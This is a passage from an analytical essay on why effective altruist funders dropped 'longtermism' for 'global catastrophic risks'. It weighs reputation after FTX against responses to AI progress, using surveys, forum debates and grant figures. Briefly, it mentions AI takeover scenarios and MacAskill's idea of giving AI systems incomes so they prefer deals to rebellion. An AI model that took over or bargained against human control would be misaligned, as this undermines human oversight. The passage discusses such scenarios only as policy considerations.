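Some outside critics thought the movement had been hiding its aims since long before FTX. Torres had accused the organisers of the 2022 book campaign of promoting a milder view than they held. Gleiberman (2023) made the same accusation about the movement's whole history in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, a discussion paper from the University of Antwerp.

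Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student, had followed the movement's websites and forums for four years without joining in. She did not try to interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with one another. She based the paper on 4,836 documents, chosen from a collection of more than 12,000.

She argues that phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" have two meanings. In books and articles for the public they suggest malaria nets and randomised trials, while committed members use them to mean AI safety and existential risk. Newcomers join with the first meaning in mind and move towards the second in small steps, each presented in the same reassuring words. The Centre for Effective Altruism described the process as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom. The movement's leaders can answer anyone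 who complains of being misled by saying that they only ever promised to do good.

The paper's best evidence is what members themselves wrote. In 2011 a student remarked on a forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, replied that this was exactly right for the group's public face and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. That year Scott Alexander, who supported charities working on AI risk, agreed that people like him should be fairly quiet about it in public. In 2022 he urged the movement to open with the danger that AI might kill everyone. AI had become much easier to discuss by then, and he may have been judging what listeners would accept both times.

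Gleiberman also discussed the 2022 argument over whether to talk about longtermism or existential risk. She thought the label made no difference because supporters of both recommend the same activities, and that the movement's leaders wanted whichever message worked best for a given audience. She cited MacAskill's reply to Alexander, in which he recommended "a toolkit of memes" to suit different contexts, but he also limited the memes to ones "that we believe". Someone who holds two beliefs and mentions the one that suits the listener isn't lying, but may mislead the listener about which belief matters more to the speaker.

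A second paper, *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman, 2023), makes a stronger charge, calling the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism", the project of using technology to enhance human beings, defeat ageing and eventually settle space. On this account, "longtermism" was a new name for an older programme, and "global catastrophic risk" would be the next name for it.

The quotations show that some influential members wanted to lead with poverty while caring more about AI, but they don't show a single strategy. Gleiberman also quotes members who objected to the practice. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan asked people to name the cause they really thought best, even if it put listeners off. By 2019 a guide for local groups advised them to mention AI to newcomers, so that nobody would feel the movement had lured them in with one cause and switched to another. Gleiberman wrote that the AI agenda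 had been "hidden in plain sight" and that she did not doubt members' sincerity.

A reader of the paper pointed out that some ambiguity would also have arisen without anyone planning it. People who agree to do as much good as they can will use the same slogan, even though they will choose malaria nets if they think nobody can influence the far future and often AI safety if they think somebody can.

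Gleiberman thought the movement hid AI behind global poverty, while Barnes thought it was starting to hide the far future behind AI and pandemics. The 2023 vocabulary largely resolves Gleiberman's complaint, because a student who applies for a fellowship on global catastrophic risks knows from the start what it is about. It may make Barnes's complaint worse, since the student may never hear that some of the fellowship's funders support it for the sake of people who will live in a million years.

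### What the movement's leaders thought in 2023

In March 2023 Alexander Berger asked a small group of leaders whether the movement should recruit less under the name of effective altruism and more for particular causes. The stated reasons for the discussion were the FTX collapse, rapid progress in AI, and the growing number of mainstream figures who took the risks of AI seriously.

The group had eight members. Four were from Open Philanthropy, including Berger, Zabel and James Snowden, who led another of its teams. Max Dalton and Nicole Ross came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They exchanged memos, gathered a little evidence on how FTX had affected the movement's image among the people it most wanted to reach, and met twice. They ended the discussions there, partly because they had struggled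 to find disagreements that would affect anyone's decisions, and all eight then answered an anonymous survey.

They answered most questions on a scale from 0 (very strongly disagree) to 10 (very strongly agree). On the first question below, 5 meant keeping the existing balance and 10 meant moving all outreach to particular causes. On the second, 5 meant moderate damage and 10 meant catastrophic damage.

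| Question or proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| How far should outreach shift from effective altruism to particular causes? | Mostly 6 to 8, with one 3 |
| How much did FTX and related events damage the effective altruism brand? | 3 to 6, mean 4.5 |
| Avoid big media pushes about effective altruism for the foreseeable future | Seven at 6 to 8, one at 4 |
| Much outreach understates how far existential risk motivates it, in a problematic way | Six at 6 to 8, two at 3 |
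| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its focus on longtermism or existential risk | Five at 6 to 10, one neutral, two at 2 to 4 |
| Replace at least one large conference with one on existential risk or AI risk | 7 to 9, mean 7.9 |
| Replace all the EA Global conferences with ones on particular causes | Three at 6 to 9, five at 1 to 4 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0 to 3 |
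| Take "EA" out of the name of the movement's forum | Three at 6 to 8, five at 1 to 4 |
| Open Philanthropy should fund promising AI safety community projects generously | Seven at 7 to 9, one neutral |

Two of the survey answers support the view that leaders were managing the movement's reputation. The leaders thought FTX had done real but not catastrophic damage, and nearly all wanted to avoid big media campaigns about effective altruism. MacAskill had led a very large campaign for longtermism the summer before, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell how he answered.

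Other answers point to motives besides embarrassment. Nobody in the group wanted to abandon the brand, as leaders preoccupied with it might have. They favoured a conference on existential or AI risk mainly to learn whether it would work. The Centre for Effective Altruism was already looking into the idea, partly at Open Philanthropy's prompting, and this led to the Bay Area conference of February 2024.

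The most awkward answer for the movement is the one about understating motives. Six of eight leaders anonymously agreed with a milder version of Gleiberman's charge. They thought too much recruitment in the name of effective altruism played down how much it was really about existential risk. Honesty was therefore a reason to switch to the language of catastrophic risk, and it would have applied even if FTX had never failed. The two leaders who gave a 3 evidently saw less of a problem, and the published account doesn't explain anyone's reasons.

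The survey is limited evidence about longtermism. The group discussed when to use the language of effective altruism, and apart from the question about 80,000 Hours, nobody asked about the word "longtermism". Half the members worked for the funder whose choices are in dispute. An organiser from the movement's New York group complained that the people who dealt with newcomers face to face had no say in it.

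According to the published account of the survey, Open Philanthropy's recruitment team, still called "Longtermist EA Community Growth" in that account, expected to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular causes and less on effective altruism. This move was "already underway independently" of the group, according to the account. That fits Zabel's statement that she had been thinking along these lines since the summer of 2022, but the account doesn't date the start of the move, which might have come before or after FTX failed.

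### FTX, ChatGPT and the order of events

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The renamings all came after both events, so their timing fits both the view that the movement was escaping a scandal and the view that it was responding to AI. Berger's working group gave both events as reasons for meeting.

The essays that Nanda, Alexander and Zabel wrote before November 2022 are better evidence against this view, because nobody can have invented their argument after FTX to cover a retreat. But the essays don't show that the argument caused the renamings. Anyone who read the forum could find it between February and November 2022, yet no organisation on record removed "longtermism" from a name in that period. Longview and Giving What We Can even launched a Longtermism Fund that August. By the end of November 2023, all four names that contained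 the word were gone.

People had found the argument interesting before they acted on it. FTX or the sudden public interest in AI could have prompted them to act, or the delay could have been ordinary, since a large funder may easily take a year to act on a memo.

Reporters mostly blamed effective altruism for Bankman-Fried, and few mentioned longtermism in the first weeks, so an organisation trying only to escape the scandal should have dropped "effective altruism" first. Open Philanthropy's recruitment team did remove it, but the Centre for Effective Altruism deliberately kept "EA" in the title of its catastrophic risk conference. Longtermism had a reputation problem of its own, though, from hostile essays about the book and from its close association with MacAskill. The word was also easier to drop, because it appeared in the names of teams and a fund but not of any major organisation.

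If AI progress was the main cause, the new names might have been expected to mention AI, but most didn't. "Global catastrophic risks" also covers pandemics and nuclear war, as the old heading did, and Open Philanthropy didn't open a separate call for projects that build the AI safety workforce until 2024. Zabel's reasoning partly explains this, because a nearer danger from AI strengthens the case for talking about present danger in general, although a pandemic was no closer after ChatGPT than before it.

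The best evidence for Barnes's view is that Open Philanthropy did not explain either of its new team names when it introduced them in 2023. When it renamed its AI programme and then itself in late 2025, it published its reasons at length, and the first time it openly said that it wanted to correct a false impression of its views. A funder might not bother to explain a new name for an internal team, and nobody outside the movement was asking at the time. But a good reason that wasn't embarrassing would have taken only a sentence to state, and Zabel had already drafted one.

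Zabel's and Townsend's denials deserve some weight because both gave specific reasons. But Zabel said that for her it "isn't mostly a PR thing", which leaves room for publicity as a lesser motive. People are also unreliable judges of their own motives when one possible motive is embarrassing, as the reader who couldn't explain their own distance from the movement admitted.

On this evidence, Barnes's "almost entirely" goes too far. People at Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can had reasons for the new language that they would probably have found convincing without FTX, and six of the eight leaders in Berger's group thought the old way of recruiting was misleading. Reputation probably affected when organisations acted and how quietly they did so. It may have mattered most for Longview's fund, which existed to attract small donors from the public. The fund took its original name from a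 word that the press had come to associate with MacAskill, and Longview gave no reason for changing it.

Most of the records that could settle the matter are private. Zabel's draft from the summer of 2022 would show whether she was already proposing to rename Open Philanthropy's teams or only to change what recruiters told students. The messages in which staff chose "global catastrophic risks" would show which alternatives they rejected and whether anyone mentioned FTX. Open Philanthropy could publish the memos and the evidence on public perceptions that Berger's group collected, which would show how worried the group's members were before they filled in the survey. For the Longtermism Fund, the useful records are Longview's discussions of the new name between November 2022 and November 2023 and any donor complaints about the old one.

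## The view that dropping longtermism changes what gets done

A funder that renames its teams only to protect its reputation may still fund different work, because staff and applicants tend to take a new name literally. Barnes worried about this in 2023. He thought the language of global catastrophic risks would probably bring more money and people to some work that longtermists want done, but he expected other longtermist work to lose out. He also feared that people would understand less well why the movement worked on catastrophes.

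### A war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

Barnes's first example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

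If a war killed 99% of the 8 billion people alive today, 80 million would survive. Counting only people alive today, a war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse. A longtermist also counts the survivors' descendants. If humanity would otherwise recover and last long enough for another quadrillion people to live, the war that killed everyone would mean the loss of more than 100,000 times as many lives, and nearly all the harm would come from the last 1% of deaths.

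A longtermist funder has a reason to build shelters where a few thousand people could survive a plague, even though they would save almost nobody now alive. A funder who cares about present people would spend the money on vaccines. Vanessa, an AI safety researcher who is not a longtermist, wrote in a comment on Zabel's essay that a disaster killing 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction by her standards, since she and everyone she knew would die either way.

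The size of the difference depends on whether humanity recovers and how long it lasts afterwards. The commenter Arepo thought Barnes's argument relied heavily on the phrase "if humanity recovers". Longtermists care most about whether the survivors' descendants eventually settle other star systems, and he thought the movement was far too confident that they would. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, added in 2026 that people who escape extinction in one period might die out soon after it.

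Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk this century, 16%, illustrates Grilo's point. If humanity faced a 16% chance of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about five more centuries, in which roughly 70 billion people would be born at recent birth rates. Counting those people, the war that kills everyone would mean the loss of nine to ten times as many lives as the war that kills 99%. For humanity to expect a quadrillion more people, the risk would have to fall to about one in 75,000 per century.

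### Work that is not about catastrophes

Barnes also listed longtermist priorities that have little to do with preventing disasters. The most important is trajectory change. In his example, if humanity avoided extinction but achieved only 1% of its potential, preventing extinction would be worth one point out of a hundred, and turning that mediocre future into a great one would be worth the other 99. A programme that exists to prevent disasters has no reason to fund the improvement.

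Preventing extinction can conflict with making the long-term future better. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, he and Guive Assadi suppose that small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make civilisation 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who wants only to prevent extinction would support the world government, which MacAskill and Assadi consider the worse choice.

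The percentages are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a 5% loss in the value of civilisation, but people do disagree in this way about AI. In an interview recorded in February 2026 and published as *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill said that many people who worry about existential risk want power in very few hands until the danger has passed. He wants power spread widely, because he thinks any single ruler would probably hold mistaken values and have little reason to question them.

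Some longtermists worry most about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Preventing extinction could be harmful if the future contains more suffering than happiness, for instance because factory farming never ends. Barnes noted that this should worry not only people who put suffering first. Open Philanthropy's 2023 description of its purpose refers to "events that might cause major harm", which would hardly cover a cruel system that grows slowly and lasts for millennia.

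Patient philanthropists invest money so that they can give away more later, perhaps centuries later. A donor who fears dying in an AI catastrophe in the 2030s has little use for a fund that pays out in 2150. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor consider waiting only until an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and then spending philanthropic money on AI labour.

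The welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious, would also be easy to overlook. If billions of them suffered while humans prospered, people who count only human deaths would not see a catastrophe. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI rights and welfare would probably become a mainstream subject within five years, and that almost nobody was taking it seriously yet. Part of this work would still make sense to a funder who cares only about human safety. MacAskill thinks that an AI with an income and decent treatment would have something to lose, and so might prefer making a deal with humans to trying to take over.

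If funders took the new label literally, they would stop making some grants and could keep making others that look similar:

| Longtermist priority | What a funder would stop paying for | What it could still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a catastrophe | Shelters for a few thousand survivors | Vaccines and protective equipment for everyone |
| Trajectory change | Research on how values become permanent; campaigns for treaties that expire unless governments renew them | Preventing a coup carried out with AI |
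| S-risks | Research on how advanced AI could cause suffering on an astronomical scale | Preventing wars between states armed with AI |
| Patient philanthropy | Endowments that pay out after many decades | Reserves for an emergency in the next few years |
| Digital minds | Research on whether AI systems can suffer and what rights they should have | Deals that give AI systems a reason not to rebel |
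| Global priorities research | Philosophers and economists who compare causes | Forecasts of particular dangers |

A funder that still ranked grants by their effect on the far future would keep making the grants in the middle column, whether or not it called its approach longtermist.

### MacAskill's case for better futures

MacAskill has kept working on the part of longtermism that the new label fits worst. In August 2025 he and Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how to improve the future if humanity survives. In his forum post announcing the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), he wrote that even effective altruists put most of their effort into survival.

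In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value by how good the future would then be, as a share of the best feasible future. Such a loss could come from extinction or from a takeover by AI with worthless goals. He illustrates the model with an 80% chance of avoiding such a loss and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one, which he says is close to his own view.

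If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making a surviving future as good as possible, without changing the odds of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

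On this model, the bigger problem is whichever is lower, humanity's chance of surviving or the share of its potential that survivors would achieve. Someone who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of surviving AI, and that survivors would achieve 10% of what they could, should still care more about survival. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

The model measures only how much there is to gain, and MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that any gain would be hard to achieve. He claims only that improving the future is roughly as important as securing it. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them correctable, and settling who may claim resources in space. A sceptical forum post, *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, asked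 why no promising, new and practical idea had emerged in the eight years since MacAskill coined "longtermism". The test is strict, since it excludes AI safety, which predates the word. MacAskill responds to such doubts by arguing that AI safety and biosecurity also looked hopeless a decade ago, until people worked on them.

He also thinks work on survival will get more support from people who aren't longtermists. Most people badly want to stay alive, and by his account Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Far fewer people care whether society makes a subtle moral mistake that lasts for thousands of years. If he is right, longtermists who adopt the language of catastrophic risk move from work that only longtermists are likely to do to work that others are likely to do anyway.

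Much of the resistance has come from other longtermists. Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule works only if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. They think many futures fall in between, for example if rival groups divide up space and only some use their share well.

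Commenters on the paper's forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, raised two main objections. One commenter pointed out that Bostrom had offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and suggested that most ways of permanently spoiling the future might be bad enough to count as existential catastrophes. Another thought that America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should last. The second objection is also a practical argument for using the language of catastrophic risk, whatever a funder privately hopes for.

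MacAskill still uses the word "longtermism". *Introducing Better Futures* refers to people "motivated by longtermism", and *Beyond Existential Risk* opens with a definition of the strong version. But Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists 20 pieces by him from August 2025 to April 2026, none with the word in its title, and his forum announcement refers to "future-oriented altruists". He now begins with a vision of a good society, which he calls viatopia, from which people could steer themselves towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what those are. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he complains that almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence.

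The movement has not ignored MacAskill. Its forum held a themed week on better futures in April 2026, for which he reposted the model in more detail in *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026). Still, if even effective altruists had mostly worked on survival, there was little work on better futures to cut in 2023. The new language would then have mainly kept new projects from starting, and such projects don't appear in any list of grants.

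### People recruited to a single cause

Barnes also worried about how people would respond to new evidence. Suppose that preventing catastrophes is worth the money only if longtermism is true, and longtermism turns out to be false. An impartial altruist should then switch to helping people and animals alive today. Barnes doubted that someone recruited straight into work on catastrophic risk would switch.

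Jelle Donders, who had made a similar point to Zabel, also feared that a movement built around one danger would become dogmatic, because its members would spend less time comparing causes and talking to people who worked on other problems. Another commenter, Nick Laing, thought such a movement would struggle to keep people. He compared effective altruism to religions and the civil rights movement, which in his view lasted because they had a worked-out philosophy. He expected many people to agree that extinction would be bad but very few to devote their lives to preventing it. Laing called this a hot take and suggested testing it by starting a group without recruiting from effective altruism.

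Some members later thought they could see the change happening. One wrote on the forum about meeting people who had finished an introductory AI safety course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. The writer also thought that AI policy groups were taking on safer, more conventional questions to win influence, and might forget what they wanted it for. A reader described how that could happen. A group hires people for their connections, the staff who care most about existential risk dislike the new culture and leave, and by the time the group can affect the risk, it no longer wants to. These are impressions from people who already regretted the change, and the reader did not know which kind of drift was most common.

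The argument about method matters more in some jobs than in others. A virologist who joins a biosecurity project would probably stay in virology whatever happened to the case for longtermism, which would do the project little harm. But a grantmaker or careers adviser who cannot change their mind could misdirect a lot of money and many careers. Because so many people in the field in 2022 had come through effective altruism, any loss would appear only as people from other backgrounds replaced them.

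In response to the objection about new evidence, Zabel agreed that people were still very unsure which strategies were best, but thought the prospect of powerful technology arriving soon would probably remain plausible enough to justify a strong focus on existential risk. She also wanted to move only part of recruitment away from effective altruism, so the movement would still produce people who compare causes, though they would make up a smaller share of the field.

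### Why the cost may be smaller

The most direct reply to Barnes is that longtermists can fund the same work under another name. Giving What We Can had told him it would still recommend charities that made sense only to a longtermist, and by late 2025 Open Philanthropy was expressing interest in "better futures" under a title that did not mention them.

People who care only about the present generation may also want some of what Barnes thought they would neglect. MacAskill and Assadi think decisions about AI could permanently lock in values and institutions within the lifetimes of people now alive. Anyone who expects to live under a permanent dictatorship has a reason to oppose it that doesn't depend on concern for future generations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Barnes that advanced technology might make existing people's lives more than a thousand times better, through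 changes such as immortality and greater intelligence. He thought effective altruists differed mainly in how far they would follow strange arguments, more than in whether they counted future people.

Greenblatt could imagine the focus on catastrophes crowding out the broader view that this century might be the most important in history. He also thought that people who valued only experiences somewhat like those they have now might do better to speed AI up than to make it safer, which is nearly the opposite of what longtermist funders had been paying for.

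In a comment on Zabel's essay, Jaime Sevilla argued that cost-benefit analysis of global catastrophic risks, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley had proposed it for governments, preserves most of longtermism's practical implications without any assumptions about the distant future. His argument is more convincing for pandemics and AI accidents than for the middle column of the table, because a government that adds up what its citizens would pay to stay alive has no way to value the welfare of digital minds.

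Arepo went further and thought a real shift towards lesser catastrophes would correct a mistake. He wrote that longtermists had also neglected trajectory changes, with little justification beyond the difficulty of thinking about them.

Whether that would be a gain by longtermist standards depends on how lesser catastrophes affect the far future. One commenter, titotal, thought such catastrophes might be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. A virus that kills half the world is easy to imagine, but one that killed everyone would also have to reach bunkers, remote villages and Antarctica. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that the right comparison was with existential catastrophe, since a few thousand survivors could stay vulnerable to new dangers for a very long time and might never recover. Titotal saw no reason why people who could still read would fail to rebuild, and thought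 that a much smaller population would face less danger from climate change, nuclear weapons and AI.

Arepo wanted the movement either to work on nuclear war, wars between great powers and pandemics that kill "only" 90% of humanity, or to say openly that it would not. A funder that took the term "global catastrophic risks" literally would spend more on these dangers than it had under the heading of longtermism.

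## Whether money, staff and priorities changed

The Longtermism Fund is the easiest case to check, because Longview and Giving What We Can published its grants before and after it became the Emerging Challenges Fund. But the fund was very small. Open Philanthropy gave away hundreds of times as much, but its spending is harder to compare from year to year.

### The Longtermism Fund's grants under two names

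Giving What We Can's Longtermism Fund made its first grants in December 2022, the month after FTX failed, with $175,000 from 295 donors. The money was for reducing existential and catastrophic risks and for "promoting, improving, and implementing key longtermist ideas" (Giving What We Can, *Longtermism Fund*, 2022).

| Round | Name at the time | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Longtermism Fund | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $70,000; SecureBio, $60,000; Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team, $30,000; Council on Strategic Risks, $15,000 | $175,000 |
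| August 2023 | Longtermism Fund | ARC Evals, $220,000; AI interpretability research at Harvard, $110,000; Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme, $100,000; Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics, $80,000; Carnegie Endowment, $52,000 | $562,000 |
| 2024 | Emerging Challenges Fund | Six European civil society groups, $733,000; Council on Strategic Risks, $210,000; Horizon Institute for Public Service, $150,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $150,000; Pacific Forum, $50,000 | $1.29 million |
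| 2025 | Emerging Challenges Fund | Six grants for AI policy in America and Europe, talks between America and China, and research on what AI systems can do | About $1.5 million |

Giving What We Can lists only one of the nine grants from the first two rounds, $30,000 for Rethink Priorities, under longtermist ideas. It puts the other eight under AI, biosecurity or nuclear security. The Rethink Priorities team studied whether to invest in new longtermist causes, but Longview justified the grant by citing the team's research on existential risks.

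The fund's August 2023 round included no grants for longtermist ideas, although the fund still had its old name and purposes, so the change of name can't have ended such grants. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) describes the five recipients. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics received money for a research administrator's salary, which governments and large foundations rarely pay for. A donor who cared only about people alive today could have supported either, though Giving What We Can thanked donors for helping to "protect the lives of future generations".

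The largest change came in 2024, when the fund spent over half its money on groups invited to help draft the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Longview wanted to pay them quickly, and thought money from many small donors would help them stay independent of any single interest group. Drafting began that year, so the timing of the law explains these grants better than the fund's name does. The Council on Strategic Risks, which works on nuclear weapons, got 14 times as much in the same round as it did in 2022.

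The fund's stated purpose became narrower. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (Longview Philanthropy, 2025), Longview says the fund focuses on global catastrophic risks from emerging technology, and doesn't mention longtermist ideas. A project to teach longtermism at universities would have been eligible in 2022 but probably not in 2025. The fund also changed which donors its grants had to satisfy. In 2022 the case for a grant had to make sense to "most donors interested in longtermism", and by 2025 it had to appeal to a wide range of donors.

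Michael Townsend evaluated the fund for Giving What We Can just as its name changed. He wrote in his *Evaluation report* (2023) that the renaming and the handover to Longview did "not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking". Giving What We Can had started the fund and belonged to the same legal entity, and Townsend and a colleague had only about ten working days between them for each organisation they assessed. Still, the later grants are mostly consistent with his conclusion. After the evaluation, Giving What We Can split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the renamed fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, because it found no good reason to prefer either for reducing catastrophic risk.

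Townsend also pointed out that another donor would often have paid for the same projects. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, the donation page for the renamed fund, warns donors whose values differ from those of larger funders that these funders may then give less to the same recipients and have more to spend on "other longtermist projects". If someone gives $1,000 towards work on the AI Act, and a large funder who would have covered it spends the money on work on how values become permanent, the small donor has in effect paid for the work on values. Longview's small donors who read the page could therefore still learn about the longtermism behind the new name.

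The public fund's $1.5 million was a small part of Longview's work, since Longview directed over $50 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund for people giving more than $100,000, which raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, and says this lets it support riskier or confidential projects. The public grants alone therefore can't show whether Longview became less longtermist.

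### Smaller longtermist grants after FTX

The Long-Term Future Fund kept its name, so relabeling can't explain a fall in its spending. Its managers published the following figures, which exclude applications they rejected without a full review.

| Period | Paid out | Grants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $2.08 million | 34 | 54% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | 327 | 50% |
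| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36 million | 141 | 24% |

The first row comes from Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, the second from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, in *April 2023*, and the third from a later report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The fund paid out about $350,000 a month in late 2021, $760,000 a month in the second period and $490,000 a month in the third. Spending therefore fell by more than a third from an unusual peak but stayed above its late 2021 level.

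Applications grew much faster than the money. The acceptance rates imply roughly ten applications a month in late 2021, 41 a month in the second period and 61 in the third. FTX's collapse probably explains part of the increase, since people whom the Future Fund might have supported had to apply elsewhere. The release of ChatGPT probably attracted other applicants, and the published totals don't separate the two groups. Good Ventures had given $7.8 million in February 2022 to Effective Altruism Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, and some of the later fall may be due to that grant running out.

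In December 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking team opened the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) for donors who wanted to support only AI safety. The team's stated reason was that safety research had not kept up with the rapid progress of AI (*Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, 2023). The new fund had made no grants yet, so the team presented its earlier AI grants from the Long-Term Future Fund as its record, including $200,000 for computing equipment at the University of Cambridge and $231,608 for surveys on AI governance. It promised a "similar approach", limited to AI. AI safety researchers could now get money from the same people with no mention of the long-term future, while people working on institutional reform still had to apply to the older fund.

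### Open Philanthropy's spending

FTX affected Open Philanthropy through grantees, since the money Open Philanthropy managed had no exposure to the exchange. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (November 2022), Karnofsky warned that if FTX's foundation stopped giving, many more longtermist projects would turn to Open Philanthropy, which would have to be more selective. He paused most new longtermist commitments. Karnofsky ended the pause on 30 January 2023 in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, which gave new guidance on how good a grant had to be.

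Open Philanthropy kept using the word "longtermist" in public for at least some weeks after the scandal. In its review of 2022, Berger reported that the "Longtermism portfolio" had grown significantly and had used open calls to find hundreds of small projects and individuals to support. This suggests that the organisation was not desperate to drop the word.

| Year | All causes | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
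|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Over $400 million | – | – |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | – | – |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | – | – |
| 2024 | About $700 million or less | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | – | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by about September |

The totals for 2021 to 2023 come from Open Philanthropy's annual reviews, by Karnofsky and Berger for 2021, Berger for 2022 and Coefficient Giving (2024) for 2023. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) gives the 2025 total and says it was more than 50% higher than the year before, which implies the 2024 figure. The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They start in 2024, after the renamings, so they can't show whether spending jumped when those happened.

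Outsiders have tried to estimate Open Philanthropy's spending by adding up its published grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024), a forum post from October 2024, counted $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year, 68% of it for testing and benchmarking AI systems, and found that funding for technical AI safety had fallen since a peak in 2022. Open Philanthropy later put the full-year figure at roughly $50 million. The difference is partly due to grants made in the last months of the year, but Open Philanthropy's database also leaves out most of the money it directs for other donors, which was about 15% of its funds in 2024.

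Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* attributes any fall in funding for technical research after 2022 to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and to earlier technical grants that had achieved less than hoped. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to see that progress in AI had made the research more useful, because researchers could now test predicted dangers on real systems. "We're now playing catchup", he wrote. This account doesn't fit the view that Open Philanthropy quietly abandoned longtermism and so cared less about AI, or that it adopted a more popular label to spend more.

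The rapid growth started in 2025, about two years after the Longtermism team became the Global Catastrophic Risks team. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, more than in all of 2025 and well over any estimate of what the FTX Future Fund ever promised. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days from the first conversation to approval.

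The head of this work gives faster AI progress as the first reason. They now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, and point to better coding agents, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the technology. The second reason is that the AI boom may soon produce many new donors, and organisations need time to grow before they can spend the money well. Neither reason is about future generations. But a danger that seems closer is a reason to spend more whether people care about the present generation or the next million years, so the spending is not evidence of which group made the decision.

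Open Philanthropy's AI grants also appear to have grown more than old forecasts predicted. In July 2022, before FTX failed, Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, extended the trend since 2015 and predicted $105 million for 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 23 people had a combined estimate of $75.5 million for the same year (Charles, 2021, *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*). The actual figure was $351 million, more than three times Grilo's prediction. Some of the difference is probably because the later figure includes recruitment and security work that the database files elsewhere.

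One would expect a funder that took "global catastrophic risks" literally to move money towards disasters short of extinction. But the balance between the two main risks funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, barely changed. It spent about 5.6 times as much on AI as on biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. Even within biosecurity, the 2024 work it chose to highlight was about mirror bacteria rather than ordinary epidemics. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which scientists called an unprecedented danger.

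Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommended global health charities in 2021 and directed $87 million to them in 2024. GiveWell expects $175 million in 2026. If the case for AI safety had rested on longtermism and the funder had stopped believing in longtermism, AI's share of funding should have shrunk in favor of charities like these, but it grew. These figures exaggerate the shift away from global health, because Open Philanthropy's work in that area also includes research and a campaign against lead poisoning.

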